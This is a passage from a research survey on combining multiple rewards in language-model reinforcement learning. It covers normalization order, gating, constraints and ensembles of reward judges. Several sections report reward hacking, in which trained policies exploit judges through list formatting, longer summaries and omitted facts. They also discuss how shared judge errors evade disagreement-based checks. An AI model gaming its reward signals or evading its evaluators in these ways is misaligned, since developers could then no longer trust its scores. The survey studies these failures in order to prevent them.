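These gains may come from a change in how much each reward counted, rather than from preserving finer differences. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so normalizing them separately also changed their relative weight. A GRPO run with the two rewards rescaled would have separated these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. Liu and colleagues did test a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which also distinguishes totals of 1 and 2. On the smaller model, that version reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format.

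For mathematics, they rewarded three models for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is too strong. Its largest accuracy advantage was on AIME, a difficult competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, and the other two also lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, so GDPO limited the loss from rewarding short answers but didn't prevent it.

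The coding experiment used up to three rewards: the share of tests passed, answer length, and whether the program ran without errors. With the first two, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With all three, the two methods had nearly the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its answers were too long.

### Stated and effective weights

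The order of normalization also determines how much influence each weight has. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out the effect exactly. If developers add the rewards first, each output's advantage is

$$A = \sum_j \frac{w_j \sigma_j}{\sigma_S} Z_j$$

Here $Z_j$ is the output's normalized score on reward *j*, $w_j$ is the stated weight, $\sigma_j$ is the spread of that reward within the group, and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the weighted total. The effective weight is the fraction in front of $Z_j$.

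Suppose fidelity scores have a spread of 0.1, aesthetic scores have a spread of 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Stated weights (fidelity, aesthetics) | Spread of the total | Effective weight on fidelity | Effective weight on aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 and 1 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The stated weight on aesthetics stays the same, but its effective weight falls by more than half. Effective weights also depend on how the scores correlate. If fidelity and aesthetics had a correlation of −0.8, both effective weights in the middle row would be 1.58, because the negative correlation shrinks the spread of the total.

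All the rewards within a group share the same denominator, so raising the weight on fidelity doesn't change the ratio between two other rewards. It can change that ratio across a batch, because the groups' denominators don't all change by the same factor.

When developers normalize first, the effective weights match the stated ones, apart from any rescaling that applies to the whole batch. According to Girgis and colleagues, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara and colleagues, 2025) proposed this before GDPO did, to stop rewards with a large spread from dominating the total.

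### When a tiny difference becomes a large signal

Normalizing each reward separately has the serious weakness that it can magnify trivial differences. This happens when a judge's scores are almost identical within a group, because they are divided by their small spread. Suppose one judge scores four images on whether they match the request, and another scores their aesthetics. Three images match and the fourth does not, while the aesthetic scores differ by a hundredth of a point. After normalization, both sets of scores have the same spread.

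| Image | Fidelity (0 to 1) | Aesthetics (1 to 10) | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 7.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 7.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 7.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 7.02 | −1.5 | 0 |

Adding the scores before normalizing gives the sensible result, because an aesthetic difference of 0.01 barely affects the total. Normalizing each score first gives D −1.5 for fidelity and +1.5 for aesthetics. These cancel, so the policy learns nothing from an image that did not match the request. D's aesthetic score would also normalize to +1.5 if D had scored 9 and the others 2. GDPO's final normalization cannot fix this because it starts from the sums, where the two scores have already canceled.

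Yes-or-no rewards can cause a similar problem without any noise. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one with a formatting error. That answer scores −3.75 for format and 0.97 for correctness, for a total of −2.78. A wrong answer in the right format totals −0.72, so training would favor it over the correct answer. If developers added the raw rewards before normalizing, the two answers would tie. Developers may want a large penalty for a rare unsafe answer, but not for a rare missing tag.

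Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, found a related problem when training a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Many of their rewards are tied at zero, so a single nonzero score gives all the tied conversations a negative advantage. They replace normalized scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to 1, and give tied conversations the average of the ranks they occupy. In a group of eight with seven ties and one higher score, this changes the advantage of each tied conversation from −0.35 to −0.14 and that of the highest-scoring one from 2.47 to 1.

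Ranks limit the effect of outliers, but they discard the size of every difference. In the table of images, the ranks cancel just as the normalized scores do, and D again gets zero. A more direct remedy is a minimum divisor for each judge, set near the smallest difference that the judge can reliably detect. With a minimum of 0.1 for aesthetics, D's advantage would be about −1.43 before further rescaling. To choose the minimum well, developers would need to know how noisy each judge is.

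### Easy rewards and conditional rewards

A policy may improve the easiest reward first, even if the developers care more about another. In the mathematics experiment, the smallest model nearly maximized its length reward within about 100 updates under both GRPO and GDPO, while its accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues then tried to protect accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. They also tried a gate that gives the length reward only if the answer is correct.

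The table gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the length limit. Before training, the figures were 55.4% and 85.6%.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 |
| Only if correct | 1 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

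Cutting the weight to a quarter improved accuracy somewhat, but the policy still kept to the length limit almost as closely. The gate improved accuracy more. With GDPO, it raised accuracy above its starting point and still removed most of the overlong answers. Developers who need nearly every answer to fit within the limit would prefer the ungated reward.

With equal weights and no gate, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a long correct one. The gate reduces the short wrong answer's score to 0, while a long correct answer still earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2.

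The formula for effective weights may explain why lowering the length reward's weight did so little under GRPO. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, only the length reward varies, so the spread of the total reward is the weight times the spread of the length reward. The weight therefore cancels, and the effective weight is 1 whether the stated weight is 1 or 0.25. The gate removes the length signal from such groups because no answer qualifies for the length reward. The cancellation cannot be the whole explanation, since the policy still favored short answers under GDPO, where the first normalization does not cancel the weight.

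Liu and colleagues conclude that the looser length limit does not improve accuracy under GRPO. This is true at full weight, where GRPO averaged 68.3% on five mathematics tests both with and without the gate. But with the gate and a weight of 0.25, GRPO averaged 70.6%, close to GDPO's 71.2%.

The gate's effect also depends on whether it comes before or after normalization. Song and colleagues apply theirs after normalization, using a language model to judge the safety of each conversation. A violation replaces the conversation's whole advantage with a fixed penalty, −λ, which makes unsafe conversations less likely even when every conversation in a group is unsafe. A gate on the reward would set all the rewards in such a group to zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

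Song and colleagues say that every violation therefore ranks below every safe conversation. This is true only if λ exceeds 5, because a safe conversation's advantage is the sum of five ranks and can be as low as −5.

### Constraints on gridworlds and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues replace fixed weights with constraints that limit how often the policy may break each rule. The multipliers that enforce these limits and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. They also compare normalizing the rewards before adding them together with normalizing afterward.

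Their simplest test is a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery. They allowed the agent to violate each rule at a rate of up to 1%. When they added the terms before normalizing, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalized before adding, the agent used some of the violations it was allowed, trained more consistently across five repetitions and ended with a better policy.

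A related test used fixed weights. When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing them, a weight of just 0.01 on lava made the agent avoid it almost completely. The formula predicts this for groups in which the agent always or never reaches the goal, because lava is then the main thing that varies. A developer who regards lava as unacceptable might welcome this result, but would have no way to relax the rule slightly. When the researchers normalized each reward before adding, changing the weight gave them gradual control over how much the agent avoided lava.

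For grade-school mathematics, they made short answers the main reward and set constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. They also ran GDPO and a version of PPO with the same kind of constraints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average length in tokens in parentheses.

| Model size | GDPO | Constraints, adding first | Constraints, normalizing first | PPO with constraints |
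|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9 (297) | 64.0 (247) | 71.2 (293) | 60.4 (347) |
| 3 billion | 77.0 (330) | 75.1 (335) | 80.2 (350) | 64.2 (753) |
| 7 billion | 76.8 (127) | 73.1 (120) | 88.7 (257) | 89.1 (328) |

For the two smaller models, constraints with separate normalization gave more correct answers than GDPO at a similar length. For the largest, accuracy was 12 points higher, but the answers were twice as long. That may be a different trade-off rather than a better method, and GDPO with a gate or a lower weight on length might have achieved similar results. The gains also depended on separate normalization, since the constrained policy did worse than GDPO on the two larger models when the researchers added the rewards before normalizing them.

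### Weights that change during training

Constraint multipliers respond to a target that developers set. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that respond to training progress instead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

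Their hypervolume-guided method measures how much each new version of the policy extends the range of good trade-offs found so far. Suppose one version scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on conciseness. It covers a rectangle with an area of 0.40, containing every pair of scores that it matches or beats. A new version at (0.6, 0.7) covers some of the same area and adds 0.12. The method then multiplies the next round of rewards by

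$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta)$$

where Δ is the added area, or the added volume with three rewards. In this example, the multiplier is 0.68. It would be 0.5 if the new version added nothing, and it can never exceed 2.

Despite the paper's title, this method doesn't change the reward weights. It multiplies the whole reward by a common factor, which can change the size of an update but not the balance between accuracy and conciseness. With standard GRPO, even the size shouldn't change, because dividing by the spread of the group's rewards cancels that factor. The paper's mixed results are consistent with this argument.

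| Training algorithm and stated priority | Fixed weights: accuracy / tokens / clarity | Hypervolume-guided: accuracy / tokens / clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| REINFORCE, accuracy | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
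| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
| REINFORCE, efficiency | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |

REINFORCE is an older algorithm in which a common factor does affect the update. With REINFORCE, the method improved all three measures under two of the three priorities, but accuracy and clarity fell under the balanced setting. If the GRPO runs used the standard division, their differences are mostly variation between runs. Variation of that size would also be enough to explain most of the gains with REINFORCE.

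Lu and colleagues' other method does change the weights. At each update, it computes the direction in which each reward would move the policy. A reward gains weight if it would move the policy strongly and in a direction that agrees with the other rewards. The weights started equal, but the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

With GRPO, this policy matched the best fixed-weight accuracy of 0.836 and used 650 tokens instead of 831. With REINFORCE, its accuracy was 0.802, against 0.764 for the best fixed-weight version, and it was also more concise. With RLOO, it was more concise and clearer but slightly less accurate than the best fixed-weight version. The answers got shorter even though the weight on conciseness fell, which also suggests that a stated weight does not reliably predict what the policy learns.

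These comparisons are sensitive to other settings. Between the two experiments, the researchers changed the learning-rate schedule and some limits on the updates, and the answer length of the accuracy-focused GRPO baseline rose from 701 to 831 tokens. That increase is more than half as large as the later improvement. The researchers also report limited gains for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

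Letting gradients set the weights is also risky for a quality such as safety. If a policy rarely produces unsafe outputs, the safety reward may contribute only a small gradient, so safety would lose weight regardless of its importance. A constraint at least ties the weight to an acceptable rate of violations.

### Fixed weights, a gate and constraints on one task

Girgis and colleagues made the most direct comparison by testing three of these approaches on the same driving task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, using rules that checked for collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving the wrong way. The benchmark score is zero for a scene if the car breaks any of these rules or runs a red light. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort.

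| Reward | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area, real scenes | Progress, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Equal weights, adding first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Equal weights, normalizing first | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Tuned weights, adding first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
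| Tuned weights, normalizing first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Gate (the benchmark score itself) | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Constraints, adding first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constraints, normalizing first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

Every fixed-weight policy scored worse than the model did before training, because the policies made more progress by leaving the road more often. The tuned weights assigned 0.8 to staying in the drivable area. This weighting had almost no effect when the researchers added the rewards before normalizing, but it helped considerably when they normalized each reward before adding.

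Constraints gave the best results but missed the target of 99% compliance with each rule. The best GRPO policy stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones, and it made less progress than before training. PPO with constraints did slightly better on synthetic scenes (0.536) and worse on real ones (0.737), so the advantage comes from the constraints and not from GRPO.

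The gate's poor result is surprising because it rewarded exactly what the benchmark measures. Girgis and colleagues argue that giving zero reward for any violation leaves the policy too little to learn from, because a path that breaks one rule scores the same as one that breaks them all. But the model already stayed in the drivable area in 79% of real scenes, so passing the gate was not rare, and sparse rewards may be only part of the explanation.

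The gate on the length reward in Liu and colleagues' experiment withheld only a bonus for brevity, so a correct answer still earned the reward for correctness however long it was. CGPO's gate, like the driving one, removed the whole reward, yet it prevented the collapse in coding. The evidence therefore favors gating bonuses that a policy could otherwise collect without doing the main task, but it doesn't show when a gate on the whole reward will work.

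### Rules instead of learned judges

Most of these experiments used rules: answer keys, token counts, unit tests and checks on a simulated car. The main exceptions are CGPO, which combined learned reward models with rules and language-model judges, and Song and colleagues' training, in which one language model scored three qualities in one call and checked safety in another. Girgis and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Xuying Li and colleagues that scored politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety with four heads on one reward model and added the scores with equal weights. None of these studies tested whether separate learned judges are better than one.

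Rules make the combination methods easier to compare, because the researchers can measure most outcomes exactly. But the main weakness of separate normalization is harder to see with rules. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, an answer key gives them identical scores and the correctness reward contributes nothing. A learned judge might score the same answers between 0.97 and 0.99, and normalizing would turn those meaningless differences into a signal as strong as the difference between right and wrong. Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as the policy improves, so the problem would tend to grow during training.

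## Training experiments that lower the reward when judges disagree

Learned judges can be badly wrong about particular outputs. One response is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, to score the same quality, then give less reward where they disagree. Most of the experiments use language models and judges of overall preference, so they provide little evidence about what to do when a safety judge disagrees with an aesthetic one.

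### Three rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of *k* judges into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The last rule subtracts λ times the variance of the judges' scores, so a larger λ penalizes disagreement more. The table applies the rules to four invented answers, with λ at 0.5.

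| Answer | True quality | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the judges score about right | 6 | 5.5, 6, 6, 6.5 | 6.00 | 5.5 | 5.94 |
| B, which one judge overrates | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 10 | 6.25 | 5.0 | 3.91 |
| C, which one judge underrates | 9 | 9, 9, 9, 5 | 8.00 | 5.0 | 6.50 |
| D, which every judge overrates | 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 8.00 |

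The mean ranks B above A because of one judge's mistake, and the other two rules correct this. But the minimum also ranks C, the best answer, below A. The penalty keeps C ahead of A as long as λ is below about 0.7. None of the rules catches D, because disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

The penalty also lets the policy earn more reward without improving. Suppose the policy replaces C with a blander answer that all four judges correctly score at 7. True quality falls by two points, but the penalized reward rises from 6.5 to 7.

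### A formula that contains all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single principle. They treat the reward for an output as a probability distribution, with the judges' scores as a sample from it. An imaginary opponent then shifts the distribution to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays a cost, set by β, for moving it away from the original. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

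$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

If β is very large, the opponent barely changes the weights, and the formula gives a value close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the distribution is normal, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ is 1/(2β).

For answer C with β = 1, the full formula gives 6.33 and the variance penalty gives 6.50. With β = 0.25, the full formula gives 5.35, but the variance penalty gives 2.00, which is lower than any judge's score. A large λ can therefore penalize an output more than even its lowest score would justify. The variance is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% with five judges.

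The derivation doesn't prove that developers should penalize disagreement. The same paper derives a formula without the opponent, in which uncertainty raises the reward. The case for pessimism is that training selects for overrated outputs, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether a penalty helps in practice. The formula with the opponent also depends on its starting distribution. For answer D, the judges' scores give a distribution with no spread, so the opponent can't shift it.

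### Early results, 2022 to 2023

The first test of ensemble uncertainty in language reward models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people preferred. The copies differed in the random starting values of their last layer and in the examples they were trained on. Gleave and Irving then used the copies' disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 for further training. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

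To find out why, Gleave and Irving generated labels with another model so that they would know the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Choosing training data gives a policy nothing to exploit, but the weak correlation also matters for penalties, because a penalty would often lower the reward for outputs that the judges had scored correctly.

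Coste and colleagues were the first to use ensembles against reward hacking in language models. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label pairs of answers. On those labels they trained five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensemble and measured the results with the gold model.

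In tests that simply picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty both prevented over-optimization, in which the gold score falls while the ensemble's score keeps rising. The mean prevented it only when the labels were clean. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

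Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point before it over-optimizes. The policy could still over-optimize the minimum of five judges, which suggests that it found answers all five overrated.

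### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agreed with their source. People labeled the training data, whereas Coste and colleagues used a model's labels.

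On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The middle-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But two models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and helpful answers. As reinforcement learning continued, their rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the drift penalty was weak. Pairs that shared pretraining agreed more. Two judges with similar scores on a fixed test set may therefore still rank outputs differently during training.

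Eisenstein and colleagues had to give the scores a common zero before combining them, because otherwise the minimum can come from whichever model gives the lowest scores overall for a given prompt. They did this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They also subtracted the standard deviation rather than the variance, so doubling every score doubles the penalty instead of quadrupling it.

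When single reward models of the largest size picked the best of several Reddit summaries, their picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. In these experiments, diversity among the judges helped more than penalizing their disagreement. The plain mean was usually the best rule for combining scores or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though rules that penalized disagreement did slightly better with smaller models on Reddit summaries.

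*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reached a different conclusion about the rule for combining scores, favoring the minimum over the mean or a penalty, partly because the minimum is simpler. Its judges share one language model and differ only in a final linear layer. Sharing a model saves computing, but according to Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence, it also makes shared errors more likely, and the minimum cannot correct those.

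Even when the judges differed in pretraining, the policies found hacks that all of them rewarded. Roughly 50% of the policies' helpful-assistant answers were lists, up from about 8% in the preference data, where preferred and rejected answers were equally likely to be lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors. Ensembles helped little on that task.

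Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated these hacks in policies trained on the ensemble's mean score, without a disagreement penalty. But policies trained on individual reward models usually learned the same hacks, so a penalty would have had little disagreement to act on. This is the clearest evidence that a policy can learn to produce agreement instead of quality. The policy can do so without detecting disagreement, because training removes hacks that earn undeserved high scores from only some judges, leaving those that work on all of them.

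The choice of evaluator also affected how much hacking the researchers saw. To judge the answers, they used a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data and a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### Later tests with language models

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the gold-model test with a 7-billion-parameter policy. They combined four reward models, using either the minimum score or a variance penalty, and report that both versions still over-optimized. This roughly agrees with the 2023 results, since Coste and colleagues also needed a drift penalty to stop over-optimization under PPO.

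Dai and colleagues also measured how a single judge's accuracy changed as the policy's responses became less familiar. The judge agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time on responses made only of word choices that its training data supported, and 58.1% of the time on other responses. They therefore penalize unfamiliar word choices directly, whether or not the judges disagree. In their tests, this prevented over-optimization and gave the highest gold scores. The penalty can catch some errors that every judge shares, but it might miss a hack that uses familiar word choices, such as turning every answer into a list.

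Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use disagreement to control how far the policy may move. In simplified form, the reward for an output *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$\bar r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where σ² is the variance of the judges' scores, π is the policy's probability of producing the output, and π₀ is the starting model's. If the policy has doubled the probability of an output, the logarithm is 0.69. The deduction is then 0.07 if the variance is 0.1, and 1.39 if the variance is 2.

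The experiments used ten reward models, all trained on the same data, to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They included 80 training runs that lowered the reward when the reward models disagreed and 80 that used an ordinary drift penalty. A larger reward model scored the results.

| | Ordinary drift penalty | Penalty scaled by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average final reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
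| Variance between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs that ended below the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The averages are statistically indistinguishable, so the benefit was reliability rather than higher quality. Runs would also vary little if the policy had barely changed, but then about half of them would end below the starting point by chance. That share fell to 5%, which suggests a real improvement.

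The method helped most when uncertainty differed greatly between outputs. In simulation, it cut the variance of the results by a factor of 16 when the outputs' variances ranged from 3 to 100, but by a factor of only 1.5 when they ranged from 3 to 10. This fits the theory that disagreement can identify doubtful outputs only if some outputs are harder to judge than others.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that each score is the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, which rules out a persistent shared bias. If every judge instead gives the same inflated score to a hack, the variance is zero and so is their formula's drift penalty. The policy could then move towards the hack more freely than under ordinary training. Their six other comparisons, with larger policies, cannot test this risk because one prompted model gave a range of possible scores, the training reward was a random draw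 from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint.

### Discounting uncertain rewards in control tasks

The largest reported reduction in hacking comes from grid worlds, not language models. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents to reach a goal worth 10 points on a grid with traps. A trap appeared to be worth 4 points but was actually harmful. The agent scored each action by

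$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-term value, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, and σₕ is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators.

On the largest grid, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. In a smaller test, an ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times per episode. An agent that measured annotator disagreement and the spread of value estimates, but didn't discount for either, visited it 13.5 times. Discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced visits to 9, and discounting for the spread alone reduced them to 4. With both discounts, visits fell almost to zero. The true return also improved, from −19.8 to −4.0.

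Singha made the problem much easier by designing the simulated annotators to disagree at the traps. One gave the traps steady, low scores, one rated them mildly attractive, and one scored them erratically, so an agent couldn't earn a high score from all three by visiting a trap. If all three had overrated the traps equally, σₕ would have been zero, and only the spread of the agent's own value estimates could have indicated the danger.

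Singha also tested simulated walking robots. On one task, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the level for stable walking and much higher returns as signs of exploiting the physics simulator, so the discounted agent's lower return is an improvement only if that interpretation is correct.

Dividing by uncertainty has another drawback for learned reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Dividing by 2 lowers a score of 10 to 5, as intended, but raises a score of −10 to −5. Developers would have to choose a zero point before using the formula, and that choice would affect which outputs benefit from disagreement.

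### Caution before training against the ensemble

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that starts closer to a trusted model can exploit its judges more in later training. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preference pairs at three levels of caution, with more caution meaning a stronger pull towards the original model. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest level of caution to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. Average disagreement among the judges also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

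The evidence is weak. Each level had only one run, and three random results would fall in increasing order one time in six. The researchers also strengthened the drift penalty in the second stage for the more cautious versions, so that change, rather than the first stage, may explain the difference.

The damage measure is also a problem. It divides the judges' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For the least cautious version, the difference fell to about −3 million. An accuracy of 0.36 would produce a number of that size if the starting accuracy were zero and the program divided by a tiny constant instead. That version's low damage figure may therefore be an artifact of the calculation.

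Sahoo and colleagues attribute their result to caution making the policy's answers less varied, but their measure of variety was nearly the same for all three versions. The experiment also doesn't test disagreement penalties, because the reward was a plain mean. The result is a reason for developers to check whether caution in one stage of training carries over to the next, but it doesn't justify avoiding caution.

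### Rewarding agreement between specialists

All of these methods use redundant judges. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Collaborative Reward Modeling, which instead includes agreement between specialist evaluators in the reward. These evaluators assess different things, such as reasoning quality and the efficiency and variety of answers. Other parts of the reward check the final answer and its format, compare it with a reference answer, and penalize repetition.

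The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 19.6% with ordinary GRPO, 22.2% with two of the specialist roles, 22.9% with three and 29.9% with four. But the fourth role also adds altered examples and outside knowledge, so the largest gain may come from better training material. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, all three versions did worse than ordinary GRPO, with the four-role version scoring 0.610 against 0.659.

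None of these results shows whether rewarding agreement helps. Yang and colleagues give no formula for the agreement term and didn't train a version without it. When each judge scores a different quality, such a bonus also favors balanced answers over better ones. An answer that scores 0.7 on each of accuracy, clarity and originality could beat one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, which has a higher average. A policy could earn the bonus by lowering its best scores to match its weakest one.

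### Asking a stronger judge

Developers can also use disagreement to decide when to get a better score. According to Hahami and colleagues, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (2025) uses a reward model's uncertainty to send hard cases to a stronger language-model judge. The cheaper reward model scores the rest.

This has an advantage over a fixed penalty. In the table of four answers, a good second judge would raise C to about 9 and lower B to about 5, while the variance penalty lowers both. Training would also be less likely to steer the policy away from original answers that divide the judges, because those answers would get a more accurate score instead of an automatic deduction.

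But the policy could still gain by producing outputs that the reward model scores highly and confidently. Answer D would never be sent to the stronger judge, just as the harmful responses that Jev confidently passed in Lee and colleagues' safety tests were never sent to the backup judge. If the stronger judge tends to give lower scores, training would favor outputs that are not sent to it.

Sending a random sample of confident cases to the stronger judge would help developers notice the problem, but would do little to stop the policy from producing answers like D. If the stronger judge checked 5% of those answers and scored them 4 instead of 8, their average reward would fall only to 7.8, still well above the 6 for an honest answer like A. Developers would have to use the results to correct the reward model or stop the run.

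## Training experiments on what models exploit

A composite reward can rise in at least three ways without the outputs getting better. The policy can sacrifice a lightly weighted quality to gain on a heavily weighted one, even if every judge scores correctly. It can exploit a judge's mistakes, or neglect a quality that no judge scores. Developers need to know which failure they are facing, because a more accurate judge doesn't fix lopsided weights and changing the weights doesn't protect an unscored quality. The table gives an example of each failure from a chatbot that answers medical questions.

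| Failure | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A trade between dimensions | The answer adds marginal facts, which raises its completeness score and lowers its conciseness score | The same judges' scores, one dimension at a time |
| A judge's error | The answer names a drug, and the judge credits it with giving the dose | A better judge that applies the same criteria |
| An unscored quality | The answer makes a false claim that no criterion covers | A judge that isn't limited to those criteria |

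In most of these experiments, one language model checks all the rubric criteria. The main exception is a study of image generators trained with separate judges.

### Trading one dimension for another

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, studied what happens within a rubric score as it rises. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, for 600 steps in separate runs on chat, science and medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. GPT-4.1 mini checked all the criteria in one call, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. In the chat run, the reward kept rising, but the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose and then fell.

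To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the chat criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total reward is an average of the five dimension scores, each weighted by the combined weight of its criteria. A dimension with many criteria in the rubric therefore counts for more, even if no one intended that.

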